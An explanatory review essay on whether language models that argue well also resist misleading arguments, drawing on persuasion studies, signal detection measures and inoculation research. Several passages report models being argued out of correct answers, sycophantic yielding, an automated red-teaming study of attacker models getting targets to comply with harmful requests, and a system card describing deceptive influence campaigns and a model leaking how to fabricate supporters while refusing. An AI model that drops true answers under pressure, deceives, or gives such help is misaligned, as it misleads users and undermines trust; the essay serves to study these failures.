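# Does skill at arguing make a language model better or worse at resisting arguments?

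## Arguing, resisting and telling good arguments from bad

Large language models can write arguments that change people's minds, but people and other models can also argue them out of correct answers. It is much less clear whether a model's skill at arguing is related to its ability to resist arguments. Practice at arguing might make a model harder to mislead, easier to mislead, or neither.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* are immortal. It correctly answered yes. The larger model GPT-4o then wrote a series of messages to push it towards no. The first only asserted that elves are not immortal. GPT-4o-mini stayed with yes, put its confidence at 5 out of 5, and explained that elves do not age but can die in battle or of grief. The next message used those same facts to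 argue that elves are "ageless rather than immortal", and GPT-4o-mini switched to no, with confidence 4. After a further message named two elves who had died by violence, its confidence in the wrong answer rose to 5. It still answered wrongly when the researchers repeated the original question in a separate check.

GPT-4o-mini had itself stated most of the facts the persuader used, but it was misled when the meaning of "immortal" changed partway through. A model better at arguing might have caught the change, since debaters often make and rebut that move. But it might also have done worse, because a model that can build a good case for "no" could also be convinced by that case.

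Newer models than GPT-4o-mini can have the same weakness. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on questions it had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Without advice, it got about 1% of them wrong. When a note before the question named a wrong answer and gave a persuasive false rationale, it got 67% wrong. The same note without the rationale led to about 22% errors even in its most harmful position, so the rationale caused much of the increase.

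In the elf exchange, GPT-4o was the *persuader*, the person or model that makes an argument to change another's answer or opinion. GPT-4o-mini was the *receiver*, the one given the argument, who may change its answer. *Persuasiveness* is how much a persuader changes receivers' answers or opinions, whether or not its claim is true. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and "manipulation" for cases where deception replaces those reasons. Persuasiveness here covers both. *Resistance* is how often a receiver keeps a correct answer or justified stance when given a misleading argument. *Discernment* is how well a receiver accepts sound arguments while rejecting misleading ones. An argument can be misleading even when every fact in it is true, as in the elf exchange.

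### How persuasive models are to people

Models already persuade people well, at least in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions, had picked the issues themselves and had each spent about eight hours on paid research. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the researchers slowed the AI to replies of about 51 words, sent after about a minute and a half, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from how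 much information the AI can supply and how fast. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

This may not carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the advantage probably doesn't extend beyond the lab.

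People are also not especially good at working out which AI to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants hold a series of conversations with an assistant about science, logic and probability questions. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation quickly learned whether to trust the assistant. A helpful assistant went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two assistants were equally persuasive.

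How much the receiver argues back also matters. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote the replies in every conversation, but some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they were persuaded more.

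### How training shapes a model

A language model is trained in stages. In *pretraining*, developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers after each batch to make the right continuation more likely. The collection includes arguments for nearly every position, so a pretrained model can continue an essay on almost any side.

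*Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) then makes the better kind of response more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, learns from the pairs without a separate model to score responses. The result depends on what the raters like. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, cite earlier evidence that raters tend to reward responses that match a user's beliefs, which would teach a model to give way to the user.

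In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training then makes those more likely. The rule might reward a correct solution to a mathematics problem, or it might reward an argument that changed a receiver's answer. In the second case, the model learns to say whatever changes answers, whether or not it is true. In *self-play*, a model trains by competing against itself or against opponents that learn alongside it, so the opposition gets harder as the model improves. A debate between two copies of one model is an example.

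In *thinking mode*, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In principle, it could use this reasoning to look for the flaw in an argument, but it could also reason its way into accepting the conclusion.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study of 19 models and 76,977 participants in which training after pretraining and prompting together raised persuasiveness far more than model size alone did.

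### Why resistance alone misleads

A model that never changed its answer would resist every argument but be nearly useless in conversation. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded*, argue that the aim should be to teach models when to accept an argument. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure both how often a model drops a correct answer when a user pushes back without new information and how often it fixes a wrong answer when given real evidence.

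Suppose two receivers each hear 100 misleading arguments and 100 sound ones. Receiver A yields to 10 of the misleading arguments and 20 of the sound ones. Receiver B yields to 20 of the misleading arguments and 90 of the sound ones. A is better at resisting misleading arguments, at 90% to B's 80%, but it also rejects 80 of the sound arguments, while B rejects only 10. A resists most arguments whether or not they are sound, whereas B yields mostly to sound ones.

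Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for problems such as telling familiar items from new ones, separates these two properties. It supposes that every case gives the observer some amount of evidence, that the amounts vary along one bell curve for real signals and another for noise, and that the observer says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For a receiver, sound arguments are the signals, misleading ones are the noise, and saying yes means yielding. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas. In the terms used here they are:

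d′ = z(sound accepted) − z(misleading accepted)

c = −½ [z(sound accepted) + z(misleading accepted)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.28, 20% gives −0.84 and 10% gives −1.28. Receiver A therefore has a d′ of −0.84 − (−1.28), or 0.44, and receiver B has a d′ of 1.28 − (−0.84), or 2.12. The criterion is 1.06 for A and −0.22 for B. It measures how reluctant a receiver is to yield regardless of the argument's quality, with negative values meaning that the receiver yields readily.

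Real models differ in the same way. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) suggested wrong answers to models that had been right and correct answers to models that had been wrong. The suggestions came without arguments, so they test a simpler kind of yielding. The table compares four of their ten models with the two imaginary receivers, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

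| Receiver | Yields to misleading | Yields to sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| B | 20% | 90% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 2.22 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 2.94 | −1.41 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −0.36 | 0.18 |

GPT-4o-mini was the most resistant of the ten models, but it also ignored about two thirds of the correct suggestions. Gemma3-4B has a negative d′ because it was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest d′ in the table even though it gave up nearly half its correct answers, so it helps to check the raw rates too. Its d′ is high because the z-transform magnifies differences near 0% and 100%. Haiku accepted 99.8% of correct suggestions, or roughly one refusal in 450 trials, and a few more refusals would lower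 its d′ noticeably. Nee and colleagues instead subtract one rate from the other, and by that measure GPT-4o comes out ahead, with 71.6 points to Haiku's 52.2.

*Represented but misread* (2026) offers some evidence that the distinction between sensitivity and criterion holds for language models. Models judged whether an AI had written a text, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Changing that share from 20% to 80% should shift a model's threshold for answering (its criterion) without improving its ability to tell the texts apart (its sensitivity, or d′). In the 14 comparisons where models were not already giving nearly the same answer every time, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. The criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model, so results from a single wording may not justify calling a model "stubborn".

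Ni's experiment shows how easily a defence against wrong notes can become a general reluctance to change answers. Showing Qwen3.5-27B its own correct worked answer before a wrong note removed most of the effect the note had when shown alone. But showing it a wrong worked answer before a correct note cut the share of errors the note could fix from 80% to 23%.

A model could also get a high d′ without reading the arguments closely. In most of these tests, models that were right get misleading messages and models that were wrong get sound ones, so a model could do well just by being more confident in its correct answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) gives reason to suspect this. Models yielded less often when their original answer was correct, but rebuttals with more reasoning persuaded them more, whether or not the reasoning was right.

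The same calculation can be applied to people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders tried to steer quiz takers toward correct or incorrect answers. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. With paid human persuaders, they did so 85.1% and 35.4% of the time. That gives a d′ of about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with humans, and a criterion of about −0.5 with Claude and −0.3 with humans. Compared with human persuaders, Claude mostly made quiz takers more willing to agree, and did not make them better at telling when to agree.

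### How the two skills might be related

Suppose someone measures persuasiveness and resistance in twenty models. If skill at arguing helps a model resist arguments, the more persuasive models should give in less often. If it harms resistance, they should give in more often, and if it has no effect, persuasiveness and resistance should be uncorrelated.

A positive correlation between arguing and resisting skill could also appear when neither affects the other, because general capability drives both. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models persuade better, and *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that weaker models are easier to persuade, although the persuader's ability made less difference in that study. Capability could also hide a harmful effect of arguing skill if stronger models resist better for other reasons. But larger models do not always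 resist better. Huang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept its correct answers 49.3% of the time on average, against 32.5% for the version ten times larger. Published measurements of both abilities in the same models are mixed, and *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports that top persuaders were among the most easily persuaded. A sharper test is to train one ability, hold general capability steady, and measure whether the other ability changes.

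Skill at arguing might also shift the criterion (how readily a model accepts arguments) without changing d′ (how well it tells good arguments from bad). A model that could object to everything would resist more misleading arguments but also reject more sound ones.

Researchers have proposed four links between arguing well and resisting arguments. The most hopeful is *counterarguing*, producing objections to a message while deciding whether to accept it, since a model that argues well may find better objections. A persuader that has used a tactic may also recognise it when someone else uses it. *Self-persuasion*, in which arguing for a side changes the arguer's own view, could instead weaken resistance, because a model that writes a case for a wrong answer may come to give that answer. Finally, a model may judge arguments by the same standards it uses to write them, in which case the confident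 tone or plausible detail that makes its own arguments convincing would also persuade it.

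## Do the most persuasive models resist persuasion best?

The simplest test is to have models try to persuade each other, then compare how they rank at persuading and at resisting persuasion. Two studies that did this disagreed. The best persuader was also the hardest model to persuade in one study, but the second easiest to persuade of nine models in the other.

### Models that argue with each other

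Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, built an automatic test called PMIYC. A receiver first gives its view of a claim and scores its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). A persuader then argues for the claim, whatever its own opinion, and the receiver replies and scores its agreement again. The persuader sends one message in the short version and up to four in the long version, which stops early if the receiver reaches 5. A final prompt repeats the claim and asks the receiver for its decision. Each receiver gives every persuader the same opening statement, so none has an easier start.

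The persuaders argued for 961 claims about matters of opinion, such as whether lab-grown meat should be on sale, and for 817 false answers to factual questions.

A receiver that starts at 4 can only move up by one point, while a receiver that starts at 1 can move up by four. Bozdag and colleagues therefore divide each change by the largest change possible in that direction, and call the result the *normalized change in agreement* (NCA). If s₀ is the opening score and s₁ the final one:

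NCA = (s₁ − s₀) / (5 − s₀) when the score rises

NCA = (s₁ − s₀) / (s₀ − 1) when the score falls

NCA is 0 when the score stays the same. A receiver that moves from 2 to 4 has covered two of the three points available, which gives 0.67. A receiver that moves from 2 to 1 gets −1, because it has moved as far away as the scale allows. A model's persuasiveness is its average NCA as persuader, and its susceptibility is its average NCA as receiver. One drawback is that a move from 4 to 5 counts as much as a move from 1 to 5.

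The main experiments used seven models, five of them in both roles. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus acted only as persuaders, and only in the short version. Bozdag and colleagues later added four newer models to the long version, including o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The table shows how the most informative models ranked in each role.

| Model | As persuader | As receiver |
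|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Best of the original models | Easiest to move on opinions with one message; much easier than GPT-4o to move to false answers |
| GPT-4o | Close second | Hardest to move on opinions with one message, but easier than GPT-4o-mini over several; very resistant to false answers |
| GPT-4o-mini | About level with larger models in short conversations | Very resistant to false answers |
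| Claude 3 Haiku | Weakest in long conversations about opinions | Easiest to move in long conversations about opinions |
| o4-mini | Best once added | Hardest to move once added |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were about 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false answers than Llama-3.3-70B, so their persuasiveness doesn't show which of the two is easier to mislead. Claude 3 Haiku and o4-mini better fit the view that more persuasive models resist persuasion better. Haiku did badly at both persuading and resisting on opinions, while o4-mini did well at both throughout. By the time Bozdag and colleagues presented the work at a conference in May 2026, they had added o4-mini's success at both to the abstract.

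The persuaders ranked in roughly the same order across settings, but the receivers did not. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were flexible about opinions and firm about facts, which is sensible. A receiver that changes its opinion about lab-grown meat hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so only the false answers test resistance in the sense used here.

PMIYC also never has a persuader argue for a true answer to a receiver that has the facts wrong, so a model could resist false answers very well by ignoring every argument. This is a concern for GPT-4o-mini but less of one for GPT-4o, which accepted correct suggestions much more readily than GPT-4o-mini in tests by Nee and colleagues.

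### Whether the scores measure persuasion

The results depend on receivers' reports of their own agreement, which are not always reliable. In one conversation, a persuader argued that people who swallow watermelon seeds grow watermelons in their stomachs. Llama-3.3-70B ended by choosing "completely support", though it had not come to believe the claim. It explained that the claim could be useful as a humorous exaggeration when teaching people about nutrition.

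Bozdag and colleagues checked for this by also having receivers pick from written-out positions, telling them to judge the claim exactly as stated. On false answers, GPT-4o's choice was on the same side as its score 92% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama-3.3-70B and 72% for Claude 3 Haiku. Llama's susceptibility score therefore probably includes more cases where it supported a reworded claim than GPT-4o's does.

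This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Llama and GPT-4o. When a receiver ended up supporting a false answer, the researchers gave it the original question in multiple-choice form. Llama-3.3-70B then picked the false answer 67% of the time and GPT-4o 64%, so a similar share of each model's conversions seems to have been real.

Some of the movement in Llama-3.1-8B's scores is probably noise. When the researchers asked it for its opinion of the same claims five more times, without any argument, its most common answer matched its original score only 16% of the time. For the other four receivers, the figure was between 57% and 75%.

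Other checks were more reassuring. Human annotators read 125 conversations and agreed with the receivers' reported stance (for, against or neutral) 76% of the time. Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive of the three Claude models and Claude 2 the least, as in an earlier experiment with human receivers. Asking a model to judge arguments directly would have been simpler but worse. When GPT-4o chose which of two arguments people had found more persuasive, it was right 54.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

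The two roles also overlap in long conversations, because a persuader has to respond to the receiver's objections. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku had to convince Llama-3.3-70B that a watched pot never boils. Llama objected that watching a pot does not affect the water. Haiku gave up the claim and argued instead that watching makes the wait *feel* longer. Llama agreed and reported complete support. When the final prompt repeated the original claim, Llama went back to complete opposition.

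Haiku failed here because it gave in to a good objection. A persuader's score in a long conversation therefore partly reflects its own resistance, which could make persuasiveness and resistance look related even if skill at arguing didn't help a model resist arguments. Giving in can also raise a persuader's score. Bozdag and colleagues think this sort of agreement on a changed claim explains why Haiku was unexpectedly persuasive on false answers.

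Most models also argued more effectively for claims they agreed with. A model that confidently rejects a false answer might therefore argue for it less effectively, which would make resistant models look like worse persuaders.

### Good persuaders that give in easily

Saumya Roy's 2025 master's thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, found the opposite. Roy tested nine small open models, each playing 18 invented characters, including a Ghanaian fisherman and a Russian AI researcher. A persuader wrote a paragraph in character about a statement from a collection of propaganda. A receiver, playing another character, answered questions about the statement before and after reading the paragraph.

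There were five questions, some asking whether the statement was true and some whether it was false. Roy used the probability the receiver gave to each possible answer to turn each question into a score between 0 and 1, then rescaled the five scores so that they could be treated as a probability distribution. The difference between the distribution before (P) and the one after (Q) is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, or JSD:

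JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

M is the average of P and Q. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another: KL(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log[P(i) / M(i)]. The JSD is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as P and Q move apart.

Mistral-Nemo was the best persuader, with an average JSD of about 0.15, but it was also easy to persuade. Phi-3-mini, the third-best persuader, was the easiest to persuade, moving by about 0.25 on average. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B hardly moved, at about 0.04, and was a middling persuader. Roy suggests that flexible models are better than more rigid ones at both producing and absorbing arguments.

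| Model | Rank as persuader | Rank in resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 1 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 8 | 4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 9 | 7 |

The full ranking does not support Roy's claim that the negative relation is strong. The rank correlation between the two columns is only −0.22, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With nine models, it would have to be around −0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Removing Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini changes the correlation to +0.43. Llama-3.1-8B did well in both roles, and four of the nine models belong to one family, so they are not fully independent cases.

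A more serious problem is that the JSD ignores direction. Suppose there are only two possible answers, true and false, and a receiver starts out giving a statement a 50% chance of being true. The JSD is about 0.05 whether an argument in favour raises this to 80% or backfires and lowers it to 20%, so the thesis's measure would give the receiver the same score for persuasion in both cases.

The persuaders were also free to choose which side to argue. Llama-3.1-8B, playing the Ghanaian fisherman, wrote in Pidgin English that the Ukrainian president is not a Nazi and wants peace for his people. A receiver that believed the propaganda less after reading this would have responded well to a reasonable argument, but its high JSD would make it look more gullible than a receiver that ignored the argument. The ranking therefore does not show whether Mistral-Nemo and Phi-3-mini are easy to mislead or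 just more willing to update.

A model can also look resistant because it does not understand the argument. Qwen1.5-1.8B, the smallest Qwen model, was the second most resistant. In another part of the thesis, Roy used it to judge whether texts were biased, and it flagged almost none of them, apparently because it was too small to detect the bias. It might also have missed the point of the persuaders' paragraphs.

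The thesis gives better evidence that models differ much more in how easily they are persuaded than in how well they persuade. The most easily persuaded model moved about six times as far as the most resistant one, whereas the best persuader was only about 26% more effective than the worst. Phi-3-mini moved a long way whichever model was arguing, and DeepSeek barely moved for any of them.

*SycoEval-EM* (2026) found something similar in simulated emergency care, where patients pressed 19 models playing doctors for treatment that went against guidelines. Appeals to fear, stories about other people and persistence each worked about 35% to 36% of the time. Differences between the doctor models accounted for about 64% of the variation that remained after allowing for the tactic and the medical scenario.

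If models differ so little in persuasiveness, small measurement errors can easily change their ranking. This might partly explain a weak correlation between persuasiveness and resistance.

### General capability as a common cause

Even if better measurements showed that the most persuasive models resist misleading arguments best, general capability could be the reason. Larger models tend to persuade better, and *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that larger models and reasoning models are also harder to persuade. General capability alone might explain why o4-mini did well at both persuading and resisting persuasion. *Reasoning or Rambling?* also tested models in both roles, but mainly to see how writing out reasoning affects each.

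Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) show in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* that capability can strongly affect both how well a model attacks and how well it resists attack. They tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which an attacker tried to get a target to comply with requests it should refuse. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

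More capable models were both better attackers and harder targets. The rank correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success rate was above 0.84 in the results section of Panfilov and colleagues' paper, and above 0.88 in its introduction. For each target, they took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved, and a curve based on the target's capability fitted these rates well (R² = 0.83, where 1 is a perfect fit).

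What mattered most was the difference in capability between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues converted the scores and success rates to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which lets a straight line describe the relationship. For a typical target, they estimated:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds score − target's log-odds score) − 0.79

If the attacker and the target both score 62% on MMLU-Pro, the predicted success rate is about 31%. If the target scores 80%, it drops to about 9%. A model that becomes more capable should therefore move up both the attack and defense rankings, even if skill at attacking doesn't help it defend itself.

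The R² of 0.83 leaves out four early Llama models (the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), which were much harder targets than their capability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues think intensive safety training is the reason. They also note that Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests, so some of this resistance may have come from a general reluctance to comply. Later Llama models returned to the usual trend.

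A model's success at persuading others correlated more strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with its scores on the science and engineering parts. This might mean that persuasion depends partly on understanding people, though the correlations were high for nearly every subject.

These results concern refusing harmful requests, and a model that does this well could still be poor at keeping a correct answer when someone argues against it. But the results do show that capability can produce a large correlation between two abilities. One way to allow for this is a *partial correlation*, which estimates how strongly two things are related among cases that are equal on a third.

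Take an invented example in which persuasiveness and resistance correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.8 with capability. Models that argue well would then usually resist well too. But capability on its own would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is higher than the 0.5 observed. The partial correlation is:

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)] = −0.14 / 0.36 ≈ −0.39

So among equally capable models, the better persuaders would tend to be *easier* to mislead, even though the simple correlation suggests the opposite.

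The answer also depends heavily on how well researchers measure capability. Suppose their benchmark correlates at 0.875 with the models' real capability. The two correlations of 0.8 would then be measured as 0.7, and the partial correlation would be about 0.02. The researchers would conclude that arguing and resisting are unrelated, though they would have found a moderate negative relationship with a perfect measure of capability.

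PMIYC and Roy also tested too few models to separate skill at arguing from general capability. PMIYC put five models in both roles, or nine with the later additions, and Roy tested nine. Even with twenty models, a partial correlation of −0.39 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.72 to 0.08, which includes zero.

Controlling for capability could also hide a real benefit of arguing well. If a model resists misleading arguments because it is good at finding objections, a capability test may partly measure that same skill. Training experiments, including those that train attackers and defenders together, avoid much of this problem because researchers can compare a model with its earlier version.

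### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and the strongest current models are far more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes some evidence on both persuading and resisting persuasion.

To measure persuasion, Anthropic tested whether models could run deceptive influence campaigns on simulated social media for several weeks. One campaign aimed to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and the other to inflame social divisions. The tests used "helpful-only" versions with reduced safety training because the fully trained models refused to take part.

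The closest published measure of resistance is a test of long conversations about elections in which users tried to get harmful help. In one conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of fabricated supporters. Mythos 5.1 kept refusing, but in its refusals it described how someone could put such a list together. The table shows median campaign scores out of 32 and how often each model responded appropriately in the election conversations.

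| Model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions | Appropriate responses in election conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | 90% (± 5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | 91% (± 4) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 93% (± 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | 91% (± 4) |

Mythos 5.1 was clearly the best at running campaigns and Sonnet 5 the worst, but all four models did about equally well in the election conversations. They weren't simply refusing everything, since none of them refused more than 0.17% of 300 harmless election requests in a separate test. Four models with such similar results are too few to rule out a modest relationship, in either direction, between campaign skill and performance in the election conversations.

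Other results for Mythos 5.1 are mixed. It was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But it was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to believe claims of authorization it could not verify. It was also more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to say things it knew were false, if it thought the falsehoods would do little harm.

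Capability does not seem to explain why Opus 5 was more careful than Fable 5.1 about unverified claims. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 outperforms Fable 5 on most tests. Sonnet 5, the weakest campaigner, was also much less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, as Anthropic reported in June 2026.

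The campaign scores also reflect more than persuasiveness, because a model had to create accounts, post on several platforms and cope with bans. Claude simulated the people the model was trying to influence, and Mythos 5.1 scored near the test's upper limit, so Anthropic considers it unclear whether the model would be as effective with real people. The campaign scores come from helpful-only versions of the models, while the resistance results come from fully trained ones. Safety training could therefore have changed how easily these models give in without affecting their campaign scores.

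## Counterarguing as a defence, in people and in reasoning models

Counterarguing is the most direct way that skill at arguing could protect the receiver of a message. The receiver looks for objections to the message's claim and the reasons given for it, such as a false premise, a missing fact or a word that changes meaning partway through. It then judges how serious the objections are and whether the message's reasons answer them. If a serious objection remains, the receiver keeps its own answer, and otherwise it accepts the claim.

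A person or model that argues well should find more objections to the arguments it is given. But because it can usually think of something to say against a sound argument too, finding more objections only makes it better at judging arguments if it can tell good objections from bad ones.

Suppose a receiver rejects every argument it can find an objection to. At first, it finds objections to 50% of misleading arguments and 20% of sound ones. Practice at arguing then raises the 50% to 80%. The table shows two possible outcomes. As before, d′ measures how well the receiver tells sound arguments from misleading ones, and c measures its general reluctance to yield.

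| Receiver | Yields to misleading | Yields to sound | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 50% | 80% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Finds more objections to everything | 20% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Finds more objections to misleading arguments only | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |

Resistance rises from 50% to 80% either way, but finding more objections to everything leaves d′ unchanged.

### Giving people the objections in advance

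Psychologists have studied counterarguing in people since the early 1960s, when William McGuire developed *inoculation theory*. McGuire proposed that a person who meets a weakened argument against a belief should resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. Counterarguments correspond to antibodies in this comparison, as Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues explain in *Vaccination against misinformation* (2022).

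Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe the two parts of an inoculation message. The first, *threat*, makes people realise that their belief is open to attack, which motivates them to defend it. The second, *refutation*, raises some likely objections and answers them. A message for teenagers might warn that friends will press them to smoke, mention the claim that smoking does little harm, and then explain why that claim is false.

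McGuire's early experiments used beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the benefits of brushing one's teeth. People rarely hear such beliefs attacked, so they have little practice at defending them and don't expect to need any. Giving participants more reasons for a belief did little to protect it against a later attack, but showing them objections along with refutations worked much better.

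In a 1961 experiment by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis with 130 students, reading someone else's refutations helped students resist attacks better than writing their own. One might expect the opposite if skill at arguing is what protects people. In a second experiment, 168 students read refutations, wrote them, or did both, in either order. Some then faced an attack that used the same objections, and others faced new ones. Reading worked better against the same objections but lost its advantage against new ones.

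This makes sense if most people are bad at defending toothbrushing without help. A prepared refutation gives them a better answer than they would have written themselves, but it is less useful if the attacker uses a different argument.

Later research found less difference between reading refutations and writing them. John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled many inoculation experiments in a meta-analysis. According to Compton and colleagues, they found that both methods protect people, even against objections that the refutations did not cover. The meta-analysis also raised doubts about how much threat matters. Few studies compare the two methods directly, as van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. Many newer "active" treatments are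 games or quizzes, including games in which players produce misinformation, so they differ from McGuire's writing task.

Inoculation therefore shows that having good objections helps people resist, but not that skill at producing them helps. Protection can also spread to subjects the message never mentioned. In one experiment that Compton and colleagues describe, students who received an inoculation message about unprotected sex also resisted attacks on their attitudes to binge drinking. The students might have become better at finding objections, or just warier of persuasion.

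Van der Linden and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in which inoculation made people better at telling true information from false. Some treatments slightly reduced trust in ambiguous but real news. This scepticism may come partly from studies showing people more false items than true ones, and telling participants how well they are doing seems to counteract it.

An experiment by Buczel and colleagues also suggests that inoculation can make people more selective. Participants read stories about invented events in which a source later retracted one piece of information. Without inoculation, they responded similarly to reliable and unreliable sources. Inoculated participants relied less on the retracted information when the source was both expert and trustworthy. However, they were judging the source of a correction rather than an argument.

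### People who argue well for their own side

Counterarguing can also protect beliefs that deserve to change. In experiments published in 2006, Charles Taber and Milton Lodge showed American students arguments about gun control and affirmative action and asked them to be even-handed. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on the opposing arguments and used the time to find fault with them. The students who knew most about politics were among those whose views became more extreme.

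These students knew enough to object to almost any argument, but mostly objected to the ones they disliked. This doesn't quite show that they judged arguments poorly, because the experiments had no correct answer about which side's arguments were sound, and a knowledgeable person might have good reasons to find the other side's arguments weak.

Dan Kahan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a question with a correct answer. In one version, participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the people who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who did not use it, even though 223 is the number that stands out.

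People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. Kahan and colleagues then presented the same figures as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Numerate participants did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap between political camps was larger among them than among less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues called this *motivated numeracy*. In their explanation, everyone is drawn to their first impression from the figure 223, but numerate people check that impression more carefully when they dislike the conclusion.

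Later studies, including a preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021, did not find that numerate people are more biased in this way. In research on misinformation, people who reason well with numbers tend to be better at telling true claims from false ones, as are people who are open-minded and don't overestimate their own ability to spot false headlines, according to van der Linden and colleagues. So there is little reason to think that reasoning skill usually makes people worse at judging arguments. But Taber and Lodge's results suggest that it may not make them fairer to arguments they dislike.

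### Giving models room to object

Thinking mode lets a language model write down objections before it answers, which it can't do if it has to answer immediately. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Haodong Zhao and colleagues compared the same models with thinking mode on and off.

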